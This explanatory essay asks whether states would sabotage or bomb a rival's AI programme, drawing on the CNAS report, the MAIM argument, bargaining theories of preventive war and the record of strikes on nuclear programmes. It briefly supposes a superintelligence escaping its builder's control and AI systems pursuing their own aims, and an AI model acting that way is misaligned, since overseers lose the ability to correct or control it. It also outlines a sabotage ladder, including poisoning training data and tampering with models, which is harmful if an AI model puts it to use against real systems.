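# Would states risk war to stop a rival's AI programme? The record of preventive strikes

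## The claim that states would attack a rival's AI programme

A preventive strike is an attack meant to stop a rival from gaining a capability it does not yet have. States have made such strikes on one another's nuclear programmes since the Second World War, and some strategists now expect the same to happen with AI. They think a government that sees a rival close to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) will sabotage or bomb the rival's AI programme rather than wait to be overpowered. An "AI programme" here means everything a state or its companies use to build the most advanced AI: the chips, data centres, power supply, software, trained models and staff. No publicly known attack on an AI programme has had this motive, so most of the evidence has to come from how governments have treated other weapons they feared, above all nuclear ones.

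### The American recommendation and the Chinese reply

The question reached a wider public with *Superpowers and AGI*, a report published on 27 August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The lead author, Jacob Stokes, worked on national security in the Obama administration. The report examines how the United States and China would compete if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks, were imminent or already existed. CNAS takes no position on whether or when AGI will arrive.

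One of the CNAS report's nine recommendations is that the US government run a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to prevent China from developing AGI. Two others are to set up diplomatic channels with China on AI and to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China develops it first. The recommendation on intervention does not mention bombing, but Stokes discusses it in the body of the report, where he sets out options against a state in the lead. He begins with sabotage, through physical infiltration or cyberattack, which he thinks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Missiles and bombs are "the final option", and he calls them the most dangerous. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes this passage, but its headline overstates it by presenting the last option as advice.

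*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on an earlier series of such exercises, which the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, calls "Day After AGI". Participants and a simulated National Security Advisor work through an acute crisis set off by advanced AI. The CNAS proposal goes beyond discussion. Stokes has also said that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures, which is an early step in planning an operation.

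Global Times, a newspaper under the Chinese Communist Party, responded in an editorial in early September. It called talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and noted that China and the United States are both nuclear powers. It warned that the global digital order will collapse if governments may label any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a strategic threat. The editorial overstates the report by treating CNAS as advocating strikes. It also quotes Stokes on the need to work backwards from the science to the policy, and takes this as an admission that he was after policy impact all along, when he was describing how officials of an earlier era learned about nuclear weapons. The editorial suggests how a proposal to study an attack may look from the other side, though not what Beijing would do, which matters to anyone who hopes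 that threats will calm a rivalry.

Analysts cited by The Washington Times (2026) say that the United States and Iran both attacked data centres during fighting in the Persian Gulf in 2026. One of the sites handled the banking transactions through which Iran reportedly paid its Revolutionary Guard Corps. The Guards reportedly threatened to hit the Stargate AI data centre in the United Arab Emirates if American forces bombed Iran's electricity grid. These cases are weak evidence that states would attack a rival's AI programme, because the attackers were already at war and nobody was trying to stop a future AI system. The banking site mattered because of the transactions it was already handling, and the Guards were threatening retaliation when they named Stargate.

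### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known argument that states would attack comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They describe a condition they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals respond to any state's bid for AI dominance with sabotage or attack. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear condition in which each side could still destroy the other after suffering a first strike.

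*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), which defends the paper against its critics, describes what rivals would have to fear if a state built superintelligence and kept control of it. The state would have superhuman scientists and engineers, who could develop missile defences, drones, cyberweapons and other new weapons faster than anyone could respond. It might escape nuclear deterrence altogether. Promises of restraint would not help much. In Hendrycks and Khoja's example, Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance that the system was for peaceful use only.

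If the state loses control of the superintelligence it builds, the system itself endangers the state's rivals. A rival can therefore conclude that it is under threat without predicting whether the state will keep control. But while a controlled superintelligence frightens the builder's enemies, an uncontrolled one also endangers the builder and its allies. A government that shares the danger may listen to a warning even if it would resist an ultimatum.

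On this account, either outcome is urgent because of an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no humans doing the work. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two of the critics whom Hendrycks and Khoja answer, doubt that one state could pull far enough ahead, given that the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of months into one too large to close, and that most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion. The second point is stronger, because even though nobody knows whether a recursion would work as described, a government can hardly base its security on the hope that its rival's engineers are wrong.

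Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang then lay out a ladder of measures, each more violent and harder to hide than the one before:

- Espionage comes at the bottom. Intelligence agencies find out what the rival is building and where.
- Covert sabotage follows. Insiders or hackers tamper with training data, models or chip production, so that the finished system disappoints and nobody is sure why.
- Open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or on nearby power plants come next.
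- If these fail, some leaders may contemplate bombing the data centres, although the paper treats this as probably unnecessary.
- At the top are wider hostilities, with threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

Much of the argument over MAIM comes from confusing a prediction with a recommendation. The prediction is that states will have strong reasons to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence, whether or not anyone advises them to. The recommendation is that governments should make this tendency orderly by agreeing on which activities would provoke a response, escalating step by step, leaving AI facilities somewhat exposed, and building up transparency and verification until inspections can replace sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja insist on the distinction. When critics object that bad intelligence could bring on a premature attack, they answer that any race to superintelligence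 carries this risk, and that MAIM is a way to reduce it.

The answer is fair up to a point, but its two halves are hard to separate in practice. One commenter under *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post about the paper on the forum LessWrong, complained that the paper presents a desired outcome as inevitable and so risks creating a self-fulfilling prophecy. A government that hears from serious people that its rival is bound to attack will prepare to be attacked, and may prepare to strike first. By the end of 2025 the idea was already circulating as a policy. CNAS (2025), in a commentary for The Dispatch, listed military pre-emption among the proposals in the AGI debate, alongside an AGI "Manhattan Project", and urged humility because nobody knows whether AGI is possible. RAND analysts, including Iskander Rehman, object to the threat itself and call it "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks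 and Khoja think those words describe the bid for total dominance instead.

The distinction also affects what history can show. If threats of sabotage deter perfectly, no attack ever takes place, so peace would fit both MAIM and a world in which no government ever considered attacking. Counting strikes is therefore not enough. Settling the question also requires cases in which leaders saw a dangerous programme, considered an attack and left some evidence of why they went ahead or held back.

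### Preventive, pre-emptive, covert

Writers on this subject use "pre-emptive" loosely, blurring the difference between pre-emptive and preventive strikes. A *pre-emptive strike* hits a rival that the attacker believes is about to attack. The usual example is Israel's destruction of the Egyptian air force on the ground in June 1967, when Egyptian troops were massed in Sinai, though historians dispute whether Egypt meant to strike first. A *preventive strike* hits a rival that is not about to attack and may be years away from being able to. The standard example is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, before the reactor had started up.

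*Sabotage* is covert damage to a programme, by cyber or physical means, that the attacker does not admit. The best-known example is Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010 that wrecked centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither has acknowledged it. *War* means sustained fighting between the armed forces of states, and many political scientists set the threshold at a thousand battle deaths. A war can grow out of a strike, or a state can start one to end a programme, as the United States said it was doing when it invaded Iraq in 2003.

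The kind of attack on an AI programme that MAIM describes would be preventive, because a half-trained model cannot attack anyone and hitting the data centre is meant to ensure that it never can. Hendrycks and Khoja nevertheless speak of "preemption", and compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They expect powerful states to view a rival with sole access to superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence. In the cases they have in mind, however, the imminent event is the completion of a system, which its owner might not use against anyone for years, if ever. The difference also matters legally, since many international lawyers accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, but far fewer accept it against a capability that a rival may later acquire.

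In a crisis, a state attacking a rival's AI programme might not know whether its strike was preventive or pre-emptive. CNAS divides the coming years into phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it. It warns that these phases may blur if AGI arrives gradually or unseen. A strike on a state that already has AGI would still be preventive if the aim were to keep that state from reaching superintelligence. It would be pre-emptive if the attacker believed the rival was about to use the system against it.

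### Five premises

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, recasts the MAIM argument as three key claims leading to two conclusions. To set the argument beside past decisions, it helps to ask what an attacking government would have to think. For a deliberate attack, five things are needed. The attacker

1. believes that the programme gravely threatens it;
2. believes this while there is still time to act;
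3. expects an attack to set the programme back enough;
4. expects to be able to bear the retaliation;
5. sees no cheaper way of dealing with the threat.

All five premises concern what leaders believe, so a false belief can lead to an attack as easily as a true one. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 to remove weapons that did not exist. The premises must also all hold for the same act. A cyberattack carries little political risk but may delay the rival by only a few weeks, while a missile strike may do lasting damage but have consequences that no sane leader would accept. An argument that combines the low risk of sabotage with the large effect of bombing does not describe any operation that a state could carry out.

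Of the five premises, Hendrycks and Khoja spend most effort on the belief in a grave threat. CNAS gives a reason for doubt, arguing that AGI would not bring geopolitical dominance by itself. Its owner would have to apply it to valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and sometimes this would fail. CNAS names five ways in which AGI could shift power. Two of them, new military capabilities and loss of control, resemble the dangers in the MAIM argument. The other three are faster economic growth, influence over the world's information and downstream political effects, and governments do not normally attack each other over economic growth. Evidence against this premise would be governments that watched a hostile neighbour come close to building a nuclear weapon and decided they could tolerate it, or leaders who go on treating advanced AI as an industry after their own advisers have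 warned them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that spies and cyber commands will prepare to disrupt rival AI in any case, since that is their job, but such preparation does not mean that a president would order an attack.

Time is harder to judge, because a faster recursion would be both a greater threat and harder to stop. A slower one would give rivals time to act but also time to catch up, which weakens their reason for attacking. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion could finish in days or weeks, before any rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. The premise needs a pace in the middle range, where the danger is clear while the system is still unfinished. Programmes that rivals discovered only after a successful test would count against the premise, as would governments that waited for certainty until it was too late.

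The claim also depends on the expected delay, which is how much later the programme would reach its goal because of the attack. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI programmes are unusually vulnerable because their data centres are too large and give off too much heat to go underground easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. But a delay helps the attacker only if it uses the time, for instance to catch up or force an agreement. Past programmes that recovered quickly, or that came back larger and better hidden, would weaken the case that an attack causes a useful delay. Rehman and his colleagues raise a related objection that a state would lose its programme whether it halted under threat or raced on and was attacked, so the threat gives it little reason to halt. This objection concerns deterrence, and an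 attacker might still gain from a strike even if the threat had changed nothing.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on retaliation. They are right in that MAD works by threatening punishment after an attack, whereas a saboteur in MAIM breaks the project and need not reveal who did it. But this does not settle how the victim would respond. Both governments in the case CNAS considers hold nuclear weapons, as Global Times noted, and an anonymous cyberattack is far less likely than a missile to provoke their use. Evidence that states regularly spared the programmes of rivals who could hit back hard would weaken the premise, while strikes on well-armed states that stayed limited would support it.

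The last premise, that no less drastic option exists, is easy to overlook. A government that fears a rival's AI can build its own, steal the rival's, cut off its chips, harden its own defences or negotiate. CNAS recommends several of these, and American and Chinese representatives have had instructions to set up a channel for talks on AI since their leaders met in Beijing in May 2026. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models. If that is right, a close competitor like China, which can still hope to catch up, has less reason to attack than a state that is too far behind to do so. The strongest evidence against the premise would be a record of frightened governments that could have struck but chose something else, such as building their own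 bomb, relying on an ally's protection or signing a treaty.

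## Why a coming shift in power can make war look better now than later

Two governments facing a shift in power would usually both do better with a treaty than with a war. The theory of preventive war tries to explain why they may fail to agree on one. Its modern form comes from Fearon (1995), *Rationalist Explanations for War*, which starts from the fact that fighting destroys things both sides want. Suppose two states have equal chances of winning a disputed province, and a war would ruin a fifth of it. Each can expect two fifths of the province's value from fighting, so both would do better to split it in half. A government's belief that it would gain more than it would lose from a war therefore doesn't explain why it fights, because a settlement based on the same odds would have avoided the losses.

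Fearon finds two persuasive reasons why rational governments might still fail to reach such a settlement. One is that each side knows things about its own strength that it cannot safely reveal. In 1904 Japan could not have proved to Russia how good its chances were without giving away how it planned to fight. The other is the *commitment problem*, which is that a rising state cannot bind itself not to use its future strength. While it is weak, it will promise moderation to avoid an attack, but no court or police force can hold it to the promise, and once it is strong it will gain by breaking it. Its rival can foresee this and may prefer to fight while its own chances are still good.

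RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, quotes an older definition by the political scientist Jack Levy, in which a state fights now to avoid the risk of fighting later in worse circumstances. In Fearon's version, the declining state (the one losing ground to its rival) instead fears the peace it will have to accept. When Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, the worry, as Fearon reads it, was that Iraq would have enough oil to dictate terms. An Iraqi invasion of the United States was never in prospect.

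By the same reasoning, a government could fear a rival's superintelligence even if it never expected the rival to attack with it, because the government would have to give way in every later dispute. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's reasons to the period before one state builds superintelligence and treats the commitment problem as the more dangerous.

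### A worked example

In a simple example, two states, one of them declining, have one unit to divide in each of two periods. The unit stands for whatever they dispute, such as territory, trade or influence. Both states value a unit later as much as a unit now. If the declining state goes to war in the first period, it wins with probability 0.7, and victory gives it both periods' units. Fighting also brings it losses equal to 0.2 units, which stand for lives, money and destruction. War now is therefore worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.2 units to the declining state.

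In the first period, peace gives the declining state at most the whole unit, worth 1. In the second, the rising state makes a demand that the declining state can accept or fight, so the declining state gets only what a war would then be worth to it. If its chance of winning has fallen to 0.1, a war over the remaining unit would be worth 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so it gives in and receives nothing. Peace is then worth at most 1 in total, less than war in the first period, so the declining state attacks. If its chance falls only to 0.5, the second period is worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Peace is then worth up to 1.3, more than war in the first period, so it does not attack.

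| Chance of winning later | Cost of war | Value of war now | Value of peace | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | Attack |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | Hold back |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Hold back |

Even in the case that ends in war, there is a bargain that would leave both states better off. Suppose war would also cost the rising state 0.2, so that fighting now is worth 0.3 × 2 − 0.2 = 0.4 to it. If it gave up all of the first unit and a quarter of the second, the declining state would have 1.25 and the rising state 0.75, which is more than either would get from war. But in the second period the declining state will not fight for its quarter, so the rising state has no reason to hand it over. Fearon points out that the declining state has a commitment problem too. If it could bind itself to fight later, however bad its chances, it would keep its bargaining power and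 would not need a war now.

Suppose the declining state is no longer certain that its chance of winning will fall. The chance drops to 0.1 with probability *q* and otherwise stays at 0.7. If it stays at 0.7, a later war would be worth 0.5, so peace is worth 1.5 in total. Averaged over both possibilities, peace is worth 1.5 − 0.5*q*, which is less than 1.2 only if *q* exceeds 0.6. A state can therefore attack rationally without being certain of its decline, though it must think decline more likely than not. The threshold rises with the cost of war. It is 0.75 at a cost of 0.3, and at 0.4 even certainty gives the declining state no reason to attack.

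The example leaves out some things that matter a good deal for AI. It has no allies, and the declining state cannot spend the first period arming or catching up. War in the example also settles everything, whereas a strike on a weapons programme at best preserves the existing balance for a while. Suppose a raid takes 0.1 from the declining state's total and has probability *r* of preventing the fall to 0.1. If the rising state offers the same terms as before and does not retaliate, the raid is worth 0.9 + 0.5*r*. It beats doing nothing if *r* exceeds 0.2, and beats full-scale war if *r* exceeds 0.6. A raid that does the attacker little harm can thus look attractive even when it will probably fail, but this result depends heavily on the assumption that the rising state does not retaliate.

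The model also assumes that no peacetime outcome is worth less than zero. Leaders who thought a rival's superintelligence would bring their country ruin, worth −1, would value peace at 0, so even the war costing 0.5 would look better. Much of the fear of superintelligence is fear of such ruin. The model can be used to work out what a government with that fear would do, but not whether the fear is justified.

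### How large and how fast the shift must be

The example also depends on who makes the demands. If the declining state could make them in the second period, it could hold out for 0.3 and leave the rising state 0.7, which is what the rising state could then get by fighting. Peace would be worth 1.3 to the declining state, and it would not attack. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derived a condition under which bargaining fails no matter who makes the offers. War follows if the amount the rising state can secure by fighting grows from one period to the next by more than the surplus from peace, which is what remains of the total after each side has received as much as it could get by fighting now.

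In the worked example, the amount the rising state can secure grows from 0.4 to 0.7, a gain of 0.3. The surplus is 2 − 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.4, which is larger than the gain, so a peaceful division remains possible under some rules of bargaining. If each side lost only 0.1 by fighting, the gain would still be 0.3 but the surplus would shrink to 0.2, and the declining state would attack under either rule.

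Powell also works through a version with no final period, in which war permanently destroys a fraction *d* of everything the two states could have shared. If they care enough about the future, the declining state attacks when Δ × (1 − *d*) > *d*, where Δ is the rise in its rival's chance of winning. If war would destroy a fifth of the total, the declining state would fight to prevent a shift of more than 0.25. If war would destroy half, the shift would have to be greater than 1, but a probability cannot rise by more than 1. An all-out nuclear war would presumably destroy more than half, so by this formula no shift could justify choosing one. A government might still risk such a war if it thought escalation unlikely.

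The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size, because Powell's condition applies to each step. A shift of 0.4 in one step exceeds the threshold of 0.25. If the same shift happens in four steps of 0.1, each step stays below the threshold, and the two states can adjust their terms along the way. The intelligence recursion that Hendrycks and Khoja expect would be a large shift in a single step. If AGI arrives gradually, states have more room to strike successive bargains.

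A rising state can also make itself less frightening by giving up some of its new strength. Fearon's example is the older European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make matching gains. This helps because land, unlike a promise, is hard to take back. For AI, the nearest equivalent might be a share of the chips or of the finished models. The proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang to leave AI facilities somewhat exposed serves a similar purpose by leaving a rival some means of acting later. Powell adds that, even without a shift in power, a state may attack because removing a threat once looks cheaper than paying to deter it for ever.

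Fearon himself doubts that AI will shift power enough to create this problem, in a paper for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. He argues that a state that can destroy some of an attacker's cities remains dangerous to invade, even if only the attacker has AGI. If missile defences improved, the defender could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country. An attacker hoping to destroy all the defender's nuclear weapons at once could not test the operation beforehand. Fearon concludes that being first to AGI would not bring a military advantage large enough to justify panic or an attack. In the worked example, this means that the declining state's position would not collapse in the second period.

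His argument is a strong answer to the fear of conquest. His definition of AGI includes superintelligence, but he admits he has no answer if such a system could brainwash a country's leaders, and no considered view on AI systems that pursue their own aims. A nuclear arsenal would therefore do little to reassure a government that mainly feared losing control of AI.

### When the rising state can choose whether to arm

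In these models power shifts by itself, as it does when one economy outgrows another, but a government decides whether to have a weapons programme. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro added that decision to the theory in *Known Unknowns* (2014), and this changed the theory's predictions.

Suppose that in the worked example the declining state's chance of winning falls to 0.1 only if the rising state arms, and that everyone can see whether it does. If the rising state arms, it brings on a war that is worth 0.4 to it. If it does not arm, it can keep the peace by letting the declining state have 1.2 over the two periods, which leaves 0.8 for itself. It therefore does not arm. If arming would shift the balance only a little, the threat of war is not believable, and the rising state arms in peace. Debs and Monteiro argue that a preventive war breaks out only if the declining state is unsure what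 its rival is doing.

When a state can arm in secret, it is tempted to do so because it might go unnoticed, and its declining rival has to act on suspicion. If the declining state never attacked, the other would always arm, and if it always attacked, the other would gain nothing by restraint. Under these conditions, some attacks will hit states that were not arming. If a government attacks as soon as *q* passes 0.6, nearly four in ten of its attacks will be mistakes of this kind, even if its estimates are right on average. The accused state cannot easily clear itself, because a state that was arming would also deny it. Debs and Monteiro's main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

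Under this theory, open preventive wars should therefore be rare for two reasons. The threat of attack deters some states from starting a programme, and other programmes go ahead because stopping them is not worth a war. A large AI data centre is hard to conceal from satellites, but a worried rival would most want to know how capable the models inside it are, and that is much harder to judge from outside.

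In the same RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives is more dangerous than the arrival itself, and that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Debs and Monteiro's result supports her on transparency, provided that a state will stop arming when its rivals catch it. But better information prevents war only if there is a deal that both sides would accept once they have it. In Powell's account of the late 1930s, Britain grew more willing to fight Germany as it learned that no concession it could tolerate would satisfy Hitler.

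### Power shifts that passed without war

Several wars between major powers appear to fit the theory. RAND lists eight since 1792 in which one side saw a chance to prevent its own decline, including Germany's wars against Russia in 1914 and the Soviet Union in 1941, and Japan's attack on the United States in 1941. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. But a list of wars cannot show how often a shift in power leads to one, because it leaves out the shifts that ended peacefully.

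The wars on the list also have no single cause. RAND counts Japan's war against Russia in 1904 as preventive, while Fearon uses it to illustrate hidden information. In 1914 German leaders feared Russia's growing military power, and Russia could not have made a believable promise to hold back in the Balkans once it was stronger. But Fearon notes that when the crisis began, German leaders seem to have hoped Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. He concludes that fear of decline made Berlin more willing to risk war but did not cause the war alone. He also cites Levy's view that preventive motives are rarely enough to cause a war.

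Several of the largest shifts in power in modern history passed peacefully. The United States overtook Britain as an industrial power in the late nineteenth century and then built a great navy. Britain settled its disputes with Washington, gave up its claim to a share in a future Central American canal, and reduced its naval presence in the region. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads when it lost its Eastern European allies in the late 1980s and its own republics soon afterwards, but it did not go to war with the West to stop its decline. RAND also records that the United States considered preventive attacks on the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1955 and on China in 1963 and 1964, but launched neither.

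Defenders of the theory can explain all of this. The American rise was slow, and Britain had a nearer rival in Germany, which a two-state model leaves out. A Soviet war against the West would have been ruinous. These explanations are plausible, but they also show how hard the theory is to refute. Anyone can make a peaceful outcome fit the theory by deciding afterwards that war would have been too damaging or the shift too slow. A fair test requires estimating the likely damage and the speed of the shift without knowing the outcome, which researchers attempt in statistical studies.

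In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), Erik Gartzke argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whatever finally tips two states into fighting is close to random. Fearon partly agrees. The absence of a world government is constant, so it cannot by itself explain why some disputes end in war and others do not. The theory is more useful for identifying dangerous situations than for predicting which ones will lead to war.

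### Whose estimates count

A government considering an attack has to estimate its chance of winning, the cost of war and how likely its rival is to pull ahead, and different leaders make different estimates from the same reports. Rachel Whitlark's *All Options on the Table* (2021) explains preventive strikes on nuclear programmes mainly by these differences. She argues that leaders take office with settled beliefs about how dangerous the spread of nuclear weapons is and whether a particular enemy can be deterred, and that these beliefs decide whether they seriously consider force. Her evidence includes comparisons between leaders of the same country who faced the same programme, such as Kennedy and Johnson, who took different views of China's. Such comparisons are useful because the balance of power hardly changed from one president to the next. But there are few of them, and a new president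 also inherits other problems that may affect the decision.

The bargaining model can include beliefs of this kind. In the worked example, a leader who estimates *q* at 0.5 values peace at 1.25 and does not attack. A successor who reads the same intelligence but estimates *q* at 0.7 values peace at 1.15 and attacks. The model shows what follows from each estimate, but a historian would still have to explain why the two leaders' estimates differed.

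Domestic politics is a more serious difficulty because it undermines the assumption that a state acts like a single person. Fearon sets aside, without denying their importance, wars that leaders start because they enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. Powell describes conflicts that a unified state would avoid, which arise because factions within a country cannot trust one another to keep to a division of power or wealth. For Levy, too, the effect of decline as a motive depends on a leader's appetite for risk and position at home. Predicting an attack would then require knowing who inside the attacking state stood to gain from it, as well as how fast its rival was rising.

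Karl Mueller, who led RAND's 2006 study, applies the point about beliefs to AI in the same collection as Fearon's paper. According to Kreps and colleagues, he argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe AGI can do, whatever its real capabilities. Even if a disarming first strike is technically unrealistic, fear that a rival will soon be capable of one could lead to a preventive attack. The two arguments are compatible, because Fearon asks whether governments would have good reason to attack, while Mueller asks what might lead them to. If Fearon is right about the technology but leaders do not believe him, they could start a war over a shift in power that would not have happened.

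## How often states have attacked or considered attacking nuclear programmes

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) was the first large statistical study of attacks on nuclear programmes. It covers every case the two political scientists could find from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. Such studies usually treat each pair of states in each year as one observation, with one state as the possible attacker and the other as the possible target, so that years when nothing happened also count as evidence.

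### What counts as an attack

The dataset records 16 attacks on nuclear programmes between 1942 and 2007, many of them repeated raids on the same few targets. It defines an attack as a state's use of force against facilities linked to a nuclear weapons programme, with the aim of delaying the bomb.

Other definitions give quite different totals. Malin's *Using Military Force to Prevent Proliferation* (2009) lists nine cases, including the 2003 invasion of Iraq, because he counts full-scale wars fought to remove a weapons threat. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (International Security, 2011) finds "arguably only three" attacks specifically on nuclear facilities: the Allied operations against a heavy water plant in Norway, and Israel's strikes on Iraq and Syria. She excludes the raids that were part of the Iran-Iraq War and the 1991 Gulf War.

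The attacker's aim is often unclear. Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished power reactor at Bushehr several times in the 1980s, but Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes the raids as part of a wider campaign against economic and industrial targets. Fuhrmann also says that American missiles hit an Iraqi enrichment plant in 1993 to punish Baghdad for obstructing inspectors. A strict reading of the definition might exclude both cases. Counts can also leave out sabotage. Fuhrmann includes the saboteurs who sank a ferry carrying German heavy water in 1944, but not Stuxnet. Under the MAIM argument, states would turn to sabotage long before bombing, so a count of air raids is too low for assessing it.

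The table groups the raids by attacker and target. It includes the attacks on Iran in June 2025, which came after these surveys.

| Attacker | Target | Years | Already at war? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allies | Germany | 1942–44 | Yes |
| Iran | Iraq | 1980 | Yes |
| Israel | Iraq | 1981 | No |
| Iraq | Iran | 1984–88 | Yes |
| United States and allies | Iraq | 1991, 1993, 1998 | In 1991; disputable afterwards |
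| Israel | Syria | 2007 | No |
| Israel | Iran | 2025 | No |
| United States | Iran | 2025 | Joined Israel's war after nine days |

The table already includes the United States and Iran, which resumed fighting in 2026. Russian forces attacked Ukrainian nuclear power plants in 2022, but Ukraine had no nuclear weapons programme to delay.

### Attacks in wartime and in peacetime

Most of these attacks took place during wars already under way. A state at war has already accepted most of the risks that would normally deter it, and one more bombing raid adds little to them. A peacetime strike is a better guide to what a state might do about a rival's AI programme, because the attacker has to choose whether to start the fighting.

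*Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2012) counts only two peacetime strikes since 1941, the Israeli raids on Iraq and Syria. Israel's attack on Iran in 2025 brings the total to three. The total would be higher if it included the American strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998, which came years after the Gulf War but while the United States was still enforcing its ceasefire terms.

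Israel carried out all three clear peacetime strikes, so they may be better evidence of the policy of one small country, whose leaders feared annihilation, than of how states in general behave. Malin quotes Prime Minister Menachem Begin declaring in 1981 that Israel would not allow any enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction for use against it. No other government has followed such a rule consistently, although American officials have sometimes talked as if theirs would.

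The 2010 study is also limited by its data, which stop in 2000 and include only one clear peacetime strike, the raid on Osirak. Any pattern it finds in completed attacks therefore comes mostly from states that were already fighting.

### What makes an attack more likely

Fuhrmann and Kreps find that states are more likely to attack or consider attacking a nuclear programme when the two countries have fought before, the target is highly autocratic, and their foreign policies diverge. Their explanation is that all three make a government more afraid of what the other would do with a bomb. Fuhrmann says, for instance, that Israel left Algeria's nuclear plants alone partly because the two countries had not fought a major war. He also notes that every non-nuclear state whose nuclear programme was attacked was a non-democracy.

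The estimated effect of earlier violent conflict is 2.845. If this is a change in log odds, the usual scale for yes-or-no outcomes, a history of violence makes the odds of an attack, or serious consideration of one, about 17 times as high. For a pair of states with a one in a thousand chance in a given year, this would raise the chance to about 17 in a thousand. The standard error is about 1.006, so the multiplier could plausibly be anything from about 2 to 120. Some of the effect may come from wars in progress, since states that are bombing each other tend to have a history of violence.

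Fox, Loomas and three colleagues (2020) reran the analysis in *Reproduction (with author data & code)*, using Fuhrmann and Kreps's own data and code. They obtained 2.844962, which matches the published figure after rounding and rules out an error in reporting that number. The rerun doesn't test whether the original list of cases was complete, whether another researcher would classify them the same way, or whether the effect would survive a different statistical model.

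Events since 2012 are a rougher test of the view that earlier violence between two states raises the risk of an attack. That year Fuhrmann and Kreps argued that an attack on Iran was less likely than press coverage implied, partly because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with it. The forecast held for thirteen years. Israel and Iran exchanged direct strikes for the first time in 2024, and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme in 2025. This sequence is consistent with the view, but it also shows that states with no history of open war can quickly begin fighting.

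Washington would see China as a dangerous rival on all three factors. The two countries fought in Korea from 1950 to 1953, China is autocratic, and their foreign policies often conflict. If Beijing were considering a strike on the United States, however, its target would be a democracy.

How close the target is to a bomb may also matter, though the evidence is mixed. Sobek, Foster and Robison find that nuclear weapons programmes are linked to the outbreak of armed conflict, and that the risk grows as a state nears the bomb. Braut-Hegghammer observes that states have attacked enemies suspected of developing a nuclear option but have generally left alone those on the threshold of a bomb. Both can be right, because the first study covers armed conflict of any kind and the second covers only attacks on nuclear facilities. If attackers prefer early targets, a government that waited for proof that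 superintelligence was near might wait beyond the stage at which states have usually acted.

### Kahuta and the meaning of "considered"

In the dataset, a state counts as having seriously considered an attack if a leader or cabinet-level official authorised force but no attack followed, if its government asked another to help it attack a third country, or if officials of that rank argued for a strike in private. These criteria exclude much of the talk about attacking. For example, General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, wrote in 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy the atomic capacity of any country it did not fully trust. His opinion alone would not count because he was not of cabinet rank.

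Applying the rules still requires a lot of judgement, as India's plans against Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta show. Fuhrmann reports that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi sought to destroy the plant in a joint operation with Israel in 1982 and again in 1984. She approved plans for a strike, but India called it off at the "last minute", according to one account. Her son and successor, Rajiv Gandhi, took up the idea in 1986–87. Pakistani officials also considered attacking Indian nuclear installations during the 1984 crisis.

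A researcher could count all this as one case, because the same country kept considering the same target. Another might count five, with one for each of the three episodes, one for Israel as a second possible attacker, and one for Pakistan's own plans. In data organised by year, India's interest alone could account for four entries.

The evidence is also hard to weigh. The claim that India cancelled an approved strike at the last minute comes from a book by Bharat Karnad, an Indian strategic writer. A prime minister may approve a plan because she intends to carry it out, or only so that the air force is ready if she later decides to. Governments also gain from letting a neighbour believe that they came close to attacking. But India and Pakistan took the danger seriously enough to agree in December 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations.

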